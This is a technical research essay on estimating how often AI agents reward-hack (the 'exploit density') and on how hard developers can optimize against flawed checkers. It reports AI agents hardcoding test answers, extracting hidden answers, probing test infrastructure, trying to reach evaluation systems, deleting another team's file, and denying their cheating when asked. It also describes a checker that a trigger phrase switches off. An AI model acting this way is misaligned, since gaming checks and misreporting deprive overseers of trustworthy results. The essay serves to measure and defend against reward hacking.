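The precision of the estimate depends mainly on how many exploits the sample contains. With b exploits, the standard error is about 1/√b of the estimate, so a standard error of 10% requires about 100 exploits. Finding that many takes 100,000 draws and 1,100 strict checks in Task B. In Task A, where exploits are a hundred times rarer, it takes 10 million draws and about 100,000 strict checks.

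A developer often needs only an upper limit on e. The chance that N draws contain no exploit is (1 − e)^N, or about exp(−eN), which falls below 5% once eN exceeds 3. If N draws contain no exploit, e is therefore below about 3/N at 95% confidence. Showing that e is below one in 100,000 takes 300,000 draws. If 1% of them clear the threshold, only about 3,000 need strict checking.

Finding a few exploits does not rule out a low density, but it raises the number of draws needed to show one.

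| Exploits found | 95% upper limit on e | Draws to show e is below 1 in 100,000 | Strict checks, if 1% clear the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/N | 300,000 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/N | 470,000 | 4,700 |
| 2 | 6.3/N | 630,000 | 6,300 |
| 5 | 10.5/N | 1,050,000 | 10,500 |

These limits assume that the developer chooses N in advance. Someone who keeps sampling until the result looks good enough will underestimate e.

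The test also succeeds reliably only if exploits are much rarer than the limit. If e is one in a million, 300,000 draws contain no exploit 74% of the time. If e is exactly one in 100,000, as in Task A, this happens only 5% of the time.

The number of strict checks needed depends on the ratio a developer wants to establish, not on how rare good solutions are. If m high-scoring outputs include no exploit, exploits make up less than about 3/m of such outputs, so ρ is above about m/3. On any task, 3,000 strict checks that find no exploit support a ratio of about 1,000. But if only one output in 10,000 clears the threshold, collecting 3,000 high-scoring outputs takes about 30 million draws.

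All of these calculations assume independent draws, an assumption that can fail badly when agents see one another's work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested six frontier models and about 20,000 agents, which could read a shared record of their teammates' submissions. When the record was empty, 33% of agents cheated. After seeing a cheat that the system had accepted, 94% did. A thousand agents that read the same record may therefore provide little more information than a few independent ones. A developer should run each sample in a separate context or, if the finished system will share a record, treat each whole team as one sample.

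### Mistakes by the stricter check

Let u be the share of exploits that the stricter check wrongly accepts, and v the share of good solutions that it wrongly rejects. With enough samples, the estimated ratio approaches

((1 − v)ρ + u)/((1 − u) + vρ)

| Mistakes by the stricter check | Estimated ρ, Task A | Estimated ρ, Task B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 10 |
| Accepts half of the exploits | 2,000 | 21 |
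| Rejects 0.1% of good solutions | 500 | 9.9 |
| Rejects 1% of good solutions | 90 | 9 |
| Accepts 51% of exploits, rejects 7% of good solutions | 13 | 8 |

Wrong rejections matter most when the true ratio ρ is high, because the small share of good solutions that the check rejects can then outnumber the exploits. If the check rejects a share v of good solutions, the estimate cannot exceed (1 − v)/v, however large ρ is. With v at 1%, the limit is 99.

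The last row uses the error rates of real judges. Iyengar analyzed the verdicts of eight language models on answers to 500 competition-style math problems. A randomly chosen judge accepted 93% of the correct answers and 51% of the wrong ones. A developer who used such a judge for the stricter check could hardly distinguish Task A from Task B.

Asking more judges may not help. A third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges, so a majority vote of nine random calls raised the acceptance rate for wrong answers from 51% to 53%. On a set of difficult science questions, the same majority vote accepted a quarter fewer wrong answers and 7% more correct ones. Voting improves the ratio only if it raises the acceptance rate of good solutions by a larger factor than the acceptance rate of exploits.

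A person can correct wrong rejections by reviewing everything the stricter check rejects. In Task A, about 3,000 of 300,000 draws clear the threshold. A check with a 1% chance of rejecting a good solution would reject about 30 good solutions, plus the three or so exploits, and a person can feasibly review these roughly 33 outputs.

Wrong acceptances are harder to find because they are mixed in with thousands of good solutions. Suppose an expert reviews 300 of the roughly 3,000 accepted outputs and finds no exploit. This shows only that fewer than 1% are exploits, so there could still be about 30, ten times as many as Task A's true density implies.

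One way to estimate u is to test the checker on known exploits. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, a 2026 report by the UK AI Security Institute, describes such a test of a language model that monitored agents on cybersecurity tasks. The institute compared the monitor's verdicts with manually identified examples of cheating, and it treats the resulting cheating rates as lower bounds. Known exploits may be easier to detect than new ones, so this method can underestimate u.

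Asking the model whether it cheated is not a reliable substitute for checking the samples. When AISI asked, models did not consistently admit cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half of the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating either.

Researchers can also measure e on a task with no legitimate solution. Every pass is then an exploit, so the proxy alone is enough. AISI once created such a task through a configuration error, and the model ran code on an outside service to try to access the evaluation infrastructure. However, a model may look harder for exploits after honest attempts fail, so e may be higher on an impossible task than on a similar solvable one.

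### How often models find correct solutions

Repeated-sampling studies provide evidence about g. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky et al., 2024) drew up to 10,000 samples per problem and measured coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct sample. Gemma-2B, a small model, solved 0.02% of competitive programming problems with one sample per problem and 7.1% with 10,000.

If every problem had been equally hard, with g at 0.02%, 10,000 samples would have solved 86% of them. Most of the correct programs therefore came from a few problems, so the average g is misleading here too.

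Brown and colleagues also used an estimator that applies equally well to exploits. If c of N samples are correct, a batch of k samples drawn from them without replacement contains a correct one with probability

1 − C(N − c, k)/C(N, k)

where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from N. Averaging this over problems gives an unbiased estimate of coverage for any k up to N. The simpler formula 1 − (1 − c/N)^k gives an answer that is too low on average. To estimate how often a batch contains an exploit, a developer can count exploits instead of correct samples. With 10 exploits in 10,000 draws from Task B, a batch of 240 contains one about 22% of the time.

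The coverage results for code do not measure ρ. On a set of real software issues, coverage rose from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250, but the same unit tests both accepted the solutions and determined whether they were correct, so any exploit counted as a success. On math problems, Brown and colleagues could check answers against known ones. Coverage rose from 82.9% with 100 samples to 98.4% with 10,000, while the accuracy of the answers selected by majority vote or a reward model rose by at most about one percentage point, from 40.5% to 41.4%.

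In 2026, Iyengar reanalyzed many of these samples to see whether a small pilot could predict results with thousands of samples. A curve of the kind used in 2024, fitted to 32 samples per problem, predicted coverage with an average error of 2.6 percentage points. Its average error was 7.6 points for the success rate after selection by a simulated imperfect verifier, because the curve kept rising where exploits had stopped the actual rate from growing. A formula that included the verifier's mistakes predicted that rate with an average error of 1.9 points.

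Some tasks have a low g for every available generator. Of 500 software issues attempted by 175 agent systems, 26 were solved by none of the systems, and 67 were solved by fewer than 5% of them.

### Wrong programs that pass weak tests

To measure exploits, a study needs a stricter check than the one that accepts solutions. In the 2024 study described earlier, Stroebl and colleagues used a much larger version of each benchmark's original test suite. When the penalty for a wrong program was four times the reward for a correct one, the best number of attempts was at most five for all four models they compared. The share of wrong programs among accepted ones rose steeply with more attempts for Llama-3.1-70B but only gradually for the older Code Llama models, and they could not explain the difference.

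A subset of problems with especially poor tests caused much of the effect. Stroebl and colleagues also read ten of the wrong programs and found mainly ordinary mistakes. One program was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list, but it converted decimals to whole numbers. The original tests missed this because they contained only whole numbers. Other programs failed the larger suite because they raised an error when given an empty list instead of returning an empty list. The task may not have made clear which was right, and in such cases the larger suite might wrongly reject a reasonable solution.

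Iyengar's later analysis of these and other samples shows why the ratio needs measuring again whenever the generator changes. On one of the benchmarks, 1.5% of the wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, a weak model, passed the original tests, compared with 31% of those from GPT-4o. This may seem to contradict the earlier finding that stronger models have a lower share of wrong programs among those that pass. Both can be true because stronger models write fewer wrong programs in total. If a model is correct with probability p, the tests accept every correct program, and a fraction f of wrong programs pass, then

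ρ = p/((1 − p) × f)

Suppose the weak model is correct 10% of the time and the strong one 90%. With the measured values of f, their ratios are about 7 and 29. But if the strong model's accuracy falls to 30% on harder problems and f stays the same, its ratio falls to 1.4.

A developer can adjust a reward model's threshold for each generator, which isn't possible with a pass-or-fail test suite. Iyengar compared two Llama models using 19 reward models. With a fixed threshold, the larger model's wrong answers passed more often than the smaller one's under 16 of the 19. The difference disappeared when Iyengar set the threshold separately for each Llama model so that 90% of its correct answers passed.

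Hidden tests may no longer be strict enough for current agents. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) reports that frontier coding models working on hard problems tend to find the answer somewhere instead of working it out, even though hidden tests determine the reward. More tests cannot detect this, just as they cannot detect bug fixes that agents retrieved from a project's history, so the stricter check may also have to examine the record of what the model did.

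### Published cheating rates

Several recent evaluations examine what agents did as well as whether they passed. METR (2026), an independent evaluator, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. METR counted it as cheating when the model exploited bugs in the test environment or used a strategy that the task disallowed. In one case, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup, but did not publish a percentage.

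METR measures a model's capability by its time horizon, which is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that the model completes half of the time. The estimate was about 11 hours when cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours when it counted as success. Excluding the runs with cheating gave 71 hours, with a wide confidence interval (13 to 11,400 hours) because some of the most informative tasks then had no data.

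Other studies report the percentage of cases in which agents took a shortcut. *BAITBENCH* (2026) offered seven agents optional shortcuts in machine learning tasks, such as training data that overlapped with the test data. Judges then decided whether each submitted solution relied on one. *EvilGenie* (2025) gave three commercial coding agents programming problems and recorded, among other things, how often they hardcoded the answers to test cases.

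Gray Swan's December 2026 tracker, described earlier, covers 25 scenarios in 11 environments and runs each variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one scenario, an agent that was supposed to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using.

| Study | What it counts | Agents or models | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| *BAITBENCH* | Submissions that rely on a shortcut | 7 | 20.8% to 76.1% |
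| *EvilGenie*, 145 clear problems | Hardcoded test cases | 3 | 0% to 2.1% |
| *EvilGenie*, 9 ambiguous problems | Hardcoded test cases | 3 | 22.2% to 44.4% |
| Kouremetis, baseline prompt | Runs with cheating | 22 | 33.0% on average |
| Gray Swan | Runs with cheating | 20 | 0.8% to 62.8% |

The differences between models are large, but the individual rates are imprecise. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1% of runs on the tracker, for which Faisal gives a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8%. One agent in *EvilGenie* hardcoded no test cases on the 145 clear problems, but by the 3/N rule its true rate on such problems could still be about 2%.

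Rates also vary by task. In *BAITBENCH*, agents used a shortcut in 82.5% of cases on one family of tasks and 16.3% on another, and did so less often with larger datasets. The ambiguous problems in *EvilGenie* were presumably not meant to encourage hardcoding, but an agent that cannot tell what a problem requires may find the tests easier to satisfy than the instructions.

Prompts vary in how much they reduce cheating. A prompt meant to discourage shortcuts in *BAITBENCH* lowered the rate by only about 6 percentage points. The strictest prompt Kouremetis tried was much more effective, as described earlier, but the remaining cheating shifted from searching the web towards probing the test infrastructure. A stricter prompt can therefore change which exploits are common as well as how many there are, and a checker built for the earlier exploits may miss the ones that become common.

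What an agent has seen earlier also affects how often it cheats. After seeing an accepted cheat, 70% of agents in Vaid's experiments cheated again on a new problem with an empty record, compared with 32% of agents that had seen only an empty record. Most agents also copied cheats labelled as rejected. The exploit density can therefore rise during a single search if the system keeps a record of failed attempts for later ones to build on.

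### Why a cheating rate is not a base density

All the models in these studies had already been trained extensively, usually including with reinforcement learning. As Wang and colleagues explain, strong optimization moves a model towards unusual outputs that its evaluator misjudges. A model that cheats in 10% of runs may have cheated in only one run in 10,000 before training amplified the behaviour, or it may have cheated more often than it does now before later training reduced it. We can't tell which happened from the published rate alone.

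AISI found that every model it tested attempted to cheat, but the rate of attempts did not consistently rise or fall with capability. It concludes that the details of training, including training meant to prevent cheating, have a large effect. A low rate therefore does not show that exploits were rare before training, or that they would stay rare if a developer trained the model further on a flawed reward.

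If a developer starts from a released model, the base distribution is that model's outputs, and any further optimization adds to the optimization already done in training. If the model returns an exploit in 5% of runs, and exploits outscore good solutions, best-of-10 sampling returns an exploit 40% of the time.

Even then, the developer cannot use a benchmark's rate as e. Benchmark designers may include shortcuts deliberately or select tasks where cheating is likely, and many count failed attempts to cheat. The developer has to repeat the measurement on the actual task, with the prompt and tools that the finished system will use.

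### Choosing n, q and β for a new task

Once sampling has produced an upper limit on e, the amplification limits from earlier sections show how hard a developer can optimize. Suppose the developer accepts an exploit probability of at most α. Best-of-n amplifies an exploit by at most n, and a quantilizer by at most 1/q, so it is enough to keep

n ≤ α/e and q ≥ e/α

After N draws without an exploit, e is at most 3/N, so n can be as large as αN/3. If α is 1%, the developer needs 300 such draws for every sample that best-of-n will use.

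KL-regularized training requires an additional assumption, because its effect depends on how high the exploits score. If the developer clips all rewards to between 0 and R, the ideal optimum amplifies an output by at most exp(R/β). The exploit probability then stays below α if

β ≥ R/ln(α/e)

The table applies these rules with α at 1% and R at 1.

| Draws without an exploit | Upper limit on e | Largest n | Smallest q | Smallest β |
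|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 0.1 | 0.43 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 0.01 | 0.22 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.14 |

If one output in 100 is a good solution, the first row allows too little optimization to be useful, because best-of-10 finds a good solution only about 10% of the time. With the optimization allowed in the second row, the chance rises to about 63%. The 30,000 draws used for that row would include about 300 high-scoring outputs to check strictly.

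These settings allow for exploits that outscore every good solution. If the proxy only records pass or fail, and the system submits a random passing output, the exploit probability is at most 1/(1 + ρ) for any n. About 300 strict checks without an exploit are then enough to keep it below 1%. The system can also stop at the first output that passes. On competitive programming problems, Iyengar found that this used 5% to 25% less of the budget with about the same success rate.

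Using a single setting for a mixed set of tasks can hide a high risk on some of them. Suppose e is one in 100,000 on 90% of tasks and one in 1,000 on the other 10%. Best-of-100 then returns exploits in about 1% of cases overall, but in nearly 10% on the riskier tasks. A developer who can recognize those tasks in advance should measure them separately and optimize less on them. The evidence above suggests starting with ambiguous tasks and those near the limit of the model's ability.

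For reinforcement learning, a measurement on the starting model applies only to the idealized optimum. The experiments with hidden reward words showed that actual training can make related exploits more common before anyone has sampled them. The developer should therefore repeat the two checks on intermediate versions of the model, and stop training or change the reward if exploit density rises faster than expected.

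A small pilot is often enough to choose between ordinary settings. Iyengar's method used 32 labelled samples per task in most tests, and its success rates on new tasks were within about 0.8 percentage points of the best available choice. But 32 samples on each of 70 programming tasks give only 2,240 outputs. Even if none of them were exploits, e could still be as high as one in 750. Showing that the exploit probability of best-of-100 is below one in a million would take 300 million draws without an exploit, so checking a limit that strict requires more than direct counting.

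## Estimating exploits too rare to sample

A training run or a large best-of-n search draws far more outputs than anyone can check. Suppose a developer audits 3,000 outputs from Task A, where one in 100,000 is an exploit. The audit has a 97% chance of finding none. A training run with 256 outputs per step and 1,000 steps draws 256,000 outputs. Even if training never made exploits more likely, the run would have a 92% chance of producing at least one, which training could then reinforce. By the 3/N rule, ruling out exploits this rare takes about 300,000 clean draws. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to estimate very small probabilities from fewer samples.

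### Sampling from a model that cheats more often

Importance sampling draws outputs from a different model that produces exploits more often, then corrects for the difference. Let h be that model's distribution, called the proposal distribution, and let p be the base distribution as before. With N outputs x₁ to x_N drawn from h, the estimated exploit density is

(1/N) × Σ E(xᵢ) × p(xᵢ)/h(xᵢ)

where E(xᵢ) is 1 if the output is an exploit and 0 otherwise. The ratio p/h, called the importance weight, discounts each exploit by the factor by which the proposal made it more likely. On average the estimate equals the true density, provided h gives some probability to every exploit that p can produce.

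Suppose an altered model makes every exploit in Task A 10,000 times as likely, so that a tenth of its outputs are exploits. Among 1,000 samples, about 100 are exploits, each with a weight of 1/10,000. Their weights add up to 0.01, and dividing by 1,000 samples gives an estimated exploit rate of one in 100,000 for the original model, with a standard error of about 10% of that rate. Sampling the original model directly would take 10 million draws for the same precision.

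### When the proposal misses the likeliest route

The method works this well only if the altered model makes every kind of exploit more common by about the same factor. Suppose the base model produces exploits in two ways. It deliberately attacks the tests in one output per million, and it writes careless code that happens to fool them in nine per million. The altered model attacks the tests in 10% of its outputs but writes the careless code in only one per 10 million.

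A sample of 1,000 then contains about 100 deliberate exploits and almost certainly no careless ones, so the estimate is one in a million, a tenth of the true value. About once in 10,000 repetitions, the sample contains a careless exploit, and its weight of 90 raises the estimate to 9%. The average over all repetitions is correct, but nearly every estimate is too low.

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, give a formula for the size of this problem. The variance of the estimate, relative to the square of the true probability, is

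(1/N) × [(1 − r)/r + χ²/r]

Here r is the probability that the proposal produces an exploit, and χ² is the chi-squared divergence of the base model's exploits from the proposal's. In the example, r is 0.1 and χ² is about 810,000. A standard error of 10% would take about 800 million samples, 80 times as many as direct sampling.

All 100 deliberate exploits have the same weight, so the estimate looks precise and the sample doesn't reveal the problem. Yang and colleagues point out that the proposal rarely produces the outputs that contribute most to the divergence, so a finite sample can look well behaved however large the true divergence is.

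### A test on coding exploits

In 2026, EleutherAI tested importance sampling on programming exploits. It generated 1,200 coding problems with 26 types of exploit. Each problem came with a deliberately flawed checker, a secure checker, and a hint about how to exploit the flaw. A program counted as an exploit if it passed the flawed checker but failed the secure one. For instance, one flawed checker skipped all its tests if the program contained a certain phrase.

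The researchers discarded two types with poor problems, trained GPT-OSS-20b on 14 of the remaining types, and tested it on the other ten. They used supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate examples, because it was cheaper and more predictable than reinforcement learning. They saved copies of the model, called checkpoints, as it gradually learned to exploit.

To build the proposal, the researchers fine-tuned a second copy of the original model on exploits of the tested types, without written reasoning. When this copy was allowed to reason, it still produced exploits about 34% of the time, and its reasoning usually revealed the intention to exploit. They gave the opening words of that reasoning to the model under study and let it continue. The importance weight was the probability of the opening under the studied model divided by its probability under the fine-tuned copy.

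They compared the estimates with direct measurements, which used 64 attempts per problem at the earlier checkpoints.

| Checkpoint | Estimated exploit rate | Measured exploit rate | Estimate divided by measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0000003% | 0.029% | 0.00001 |
| 6 | 0.005% | 0.3% | 0.017 |
| 15 | 0.000005% | 0.45% | 0.000011 |
| 25 | 0.031% | 1.1% | 0.028 |
| 44 | 1.2% | 6.6% | 0.18 |
| 76 | 140% | 35% | 3.9 |
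| 228 | 110% | 61% | 1.7 |

At the first three checkpoints, the estimates were too low by two to five orders of magnitude. They became roughly right only when exploits were common enough to find by direct sampling. Some estimates exceed 100% because the formula doesn't cap the weights. The first measured rate is based on very few exploits, so it could be off by a factor of several, but not by a factor of 100,000.

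A developer who relied on the first estimate would expect no exploits in a run of 256,000 outputs, but the run would contain about 74 at the measured rate.

The reasoning that preceded the exploits explains much of the gap. At checkpoint 15, 62.5% of the exploits found by direct sampling followed reasoning with no words such as "cheat" or "bypass". By checkpoint 44 the share had fallen to 16.7%, and even then the first such word typically came about 40% of the way through. Early exploits looked accidental, whereas the borrowed openings were aimed at an exploit from the start. The proposal therefore missed the way exploits usually arose, as in the example of careless code.

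For four types that the model learned late, the estimate at checkpoint 25 was 0.08%, close to the measured 0.1%. But the estimates for these types had fallen about 800-fold between checkpoints 6 and 15, so the agreement may be luck.

### Predicting which exploits will emerge

The trend in the estimates was more useful than their level. EleutherAI used the first two or three checkpoints to predict whether each type's exploit rate would ever exceed 10%. It did in six of the 16 cases. The researchers scored each method by the probability that it ranked a randomly chosen case that exceeded 10% above one that did not, so guessing would score 0.5.

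| Source of the estimate | Earlier cutoff | Later cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Openings from the fine-tuned copy | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Openings from a fine-tuned model of another family | 0.63 | 0.82 |
| Openings written by Claude | 0.27 | 0.52 |
| Probability of example exploits | 0.50 | 0.45 |

The fine-tuned copy did best because its openings were both natural to the studied model and effective. At the first checkpoint, five-word openings from the copy led to exploits 4.1% of the time, compared with 0.5% for those Claude wrote.

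The researchers consider the prediction task too easy. Eight of the ten negative cases came from models trained on unrelated data, so a method could do well by identifying which model had trained on exploits. A method that could not tell the exploit types apart within that model would still score 0.90. A real training run has no such contrast between models, and it may produce exploits for which nobody has built a proposal.

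### Building better proposals

Importance sampling has worked better on other rare behaviours. Angell, Singhal and colleagues used it in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) to estimate how often models give harmful answers to harmful requests. Their proposal was the same model with its internal activations changed to make it less likely to refuse. With 10 to 20 times fewer samples, their estimates matched those from 10,000 ordinary samples per request. About 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities near one in 10,000.

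That comparison cannot verify estimates of much smaller probabilities, because 10,000 samples rarely include an event that rare. Phi-4, a Microsoft model, was estimated to answer a particular request harmfully five times in a trillion, but to answer a paraphrase of it harmfully 0.15% of the time. An exploit density measured under one prompt may likewise be far too low for a slightly different prompt.

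To estimate the probabilities of much rarer events, Yang and colleagues trained a copy of the model to raise a score that tracked the event, with a KL penalty to keep its outputs natural. For events on GPT-2 Small with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 10 million, 128 samples from the trained copy typically gave an estimate within a factor of 15 of the true value 95% of the time. The events were simple, such as a particular token appearing in a text of up to 50 tokens, so the researchers could get accurate reference values from the model's token probabilities.

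The score in those tests was based on the probability of the same token, so the training had a precise target. Exploits can take many more forms. Yang and colleagues say the score should be high for all important versions of the event, even if it is also high for some harmless outputs. A score for reading the test files, for example, would help estimate exploits that read them but could miss all the others.

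Real examples of exploits would help to build a proposal distribution, but finding them is the original problem. *PosteriorBench* (Xun, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) compared methods for imitating a small model's rare outputs, such as answers containing a swear word, using a billion labelled responses as the reference. Rewriting the prompt took little compute, but the results never came close to the true distribution. Fine-tuning on real examples got closer than rewriting the prompt only after about a million model calls. Methods that came closer to the true distribution also gave more accurate probability estimates.

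*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, by Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), samples from the original model instead of a separate proposal distribution. It repeatedly moves computation towards unfinished outputs whose internal representations suggest that the event is likely. This was more efficient than direct sampling on safety-related tasks, but if an exploit begins like ordinary work, the early representations might contain little evidence of it.

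### Estimating without finding an example

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, call the general problem low-probability estimation. They asked how often random inputs would make a small language model choose a particular token. They used about 4.3 billion samples to measure the true probabilities, which ranged from one in a billion to one in 100,000. Each method they tested could use only about 65,000 model calls.

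They compared importance sampling over inputs with activation extrapolation, which fits a distribution to the model's internal activations and calculates how often that distribution would produce the token. Their best version of activation extrapolation splits each activation into two uncorrelated parts and assumes they are independent. Pairing every first part with every second part across 65,000 samples gives about 4 billion synthetic samples.

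Importance sampling was more accurate overall, but it has to find inputs that trigger the event. Wu and Hilton illustrate the drawback with a cryptographic hash function, which turns any input into a random-looking code. Finding an input that produces a given code is practically impossible, yet the probability of that code is easy to calculate.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) tested the methods on the same benchmark with a score that can handle estimates of zero. Importance sampling often returned exactly zero for the rarest tokens, while activation extrapolation gave estimates that were too high. The paper's own method divides the event into stages. For example, if an activation has a one in ten chance of passing each of five successive thresholds once it has passed the previous one, the event has a probability of one in 100,000.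 This method was less biased, but its errors varied more from token to token, and it relies on a fitted distribution of activations.

When the score penalized underestimates heavily, the method that overestimated did best. A developer who uses an estimate of exploit density to choose n or q should also prefer overestimates, because an underestimate permits too much optimization, while an overestimate only makes the system less useful.

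All these tests used random inputs and single-token outputs. An exploit is usually a whole program or a series of actions, so the results don't show how accurately the methods would estimate exploit density.

### Extrapolating from the riskiest prompts

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, start from the probability that each prompt produces a given behaviour. They use the highest probabilities in a small set of prompts to forecast the highest in a much larger one. Let w(n) be the probability that one prompt in n exceeds. For large n, they assume

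−ln w(n) = C × n^(−k)

and fit the constants C and k to the ten riskiest prompts. The formula comes from extreme value theory, which describes the few shapes that the upper tail of a distribution usually takes.

Suppose one prompt in 100 has an exploit density above one in a million, and one in 1,000 has a density above one in 10,000. Then −ln w falls by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. If it keeps falling by a third with each tenfold increase in n, one prompt in 100,000 has an exploit density above 1.7%. A developer could make this forecast without having seen any prompt nearly that risky.

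Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make dangerous substances. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecasts were within a factor of ten 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. Forecasts from a simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the prompts, were too low 72% of the time. Most tests measured the probability of one fixed sentence, which takes little compute. In a smaller test that sampled whole answers, the average error was a factor of about 1.5.

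The forecasts covered at most about 1,000 times as many prompts as the researchers had measured. They also assume that future prompts come from the same distribution and that the ten riskiest measured prompts show the shape of the tail. If a bug in the tests makes exploits easy on one task in 10,000, a sample of 1,000 tasks will probably miss it, and results on the other tasks may not reveal it.

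### Why adversarial search does not measure density

A developer can also search for exploits, for example by optimizing prompts or training a model to attack the checker. A successful search proves that an exploit exists. But as Jones and colleagues point out, a search may miss common behaviour by looking in the wrong place, and it may find behaviour too rare ever to occur in practice. The string of tokens described earlier, which Kwa and colleagues found by attacking a reward model, is an extreme case of such rare behaviour.

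The exploit density is the sum of the probabilities of every version of the exploit, including all the different variable names and layouts. The probability of the one version that the search found is therefore only a lower limit on the density. If that version is a 500-token program and the base model gives each token a probability of 80%, the whole program has a probability of about 10^−48. This limit is useless because an ordinary good solution of the same length could be just as improbable. In EleutherAI's prediction test, the probabilities of example exploits did no better than guessing.

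A failed search for exploits is weak evidence that their density is low, for similar reasons. A search for deliberate attacks could miss the accidental exploits that were most common early in EleutherAI's training. Adversarial search still helps developers find flaws to fix and test whether the stricter check recognizes exploits. Wu and Hilton add that it can supply a proposal distribution for importance sampling, if the developer can calculate the weights.

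### Exploit types nobody has seen

Most of these methods need a description or examples of the behaviour they estimate. The Good–Turing estimate, named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, instead gives the total probability of types that have not appeared. If f types appear exactly once in N independent draws, that probability is about

f/N

To see why, let pᵢ be the probability of type i. Type i remains unseen after N draws with probability (1 − pᵢ)^N, so the unseen types have an expected total probability of Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)^N. The expected number of types that appear exactly once is Σ N × pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)^(N−1). Dividing this by N gives almost the same sum.

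At the first checkpoint, EleutherAI found two types of exploit, once each, in about 10,000 attempts. One obtained the expected answer through an extra function argument, and the other used the phrase that switched off the tests. The Good–Turing estimate for the combined probability of all unseen types is therefore about 2 in 10,000. Because this estimate is based on only two exploits, the true figure could easily be three times as high or close to zero.

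The exploit density measured by direct count already includes this probability of drawing a new type. The estimate suggests that much of that density belongs to types that have not appeared yet, so fixing the two observed flaws might remove little of the risk.

Eight more types appeared later in training, but this does not test the estimate, because the model had changed by then. The estimate also assumes that the stricter check detects unfamiliar exploits and that future tasks resemble those in the audit. EleutherAI's attempts fit these assumptions only loosely, because EleutherAI chose one flaw for each problem.

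Suppose an audit of 10,000 outputs finds 40 exploits, five of which are the only example of their type. Even if the developer fixes every flaw found, exploits of unseen types would still make up about 5 in 10,000 outputs. Best-of-100 could then return one up to 5% of the time.
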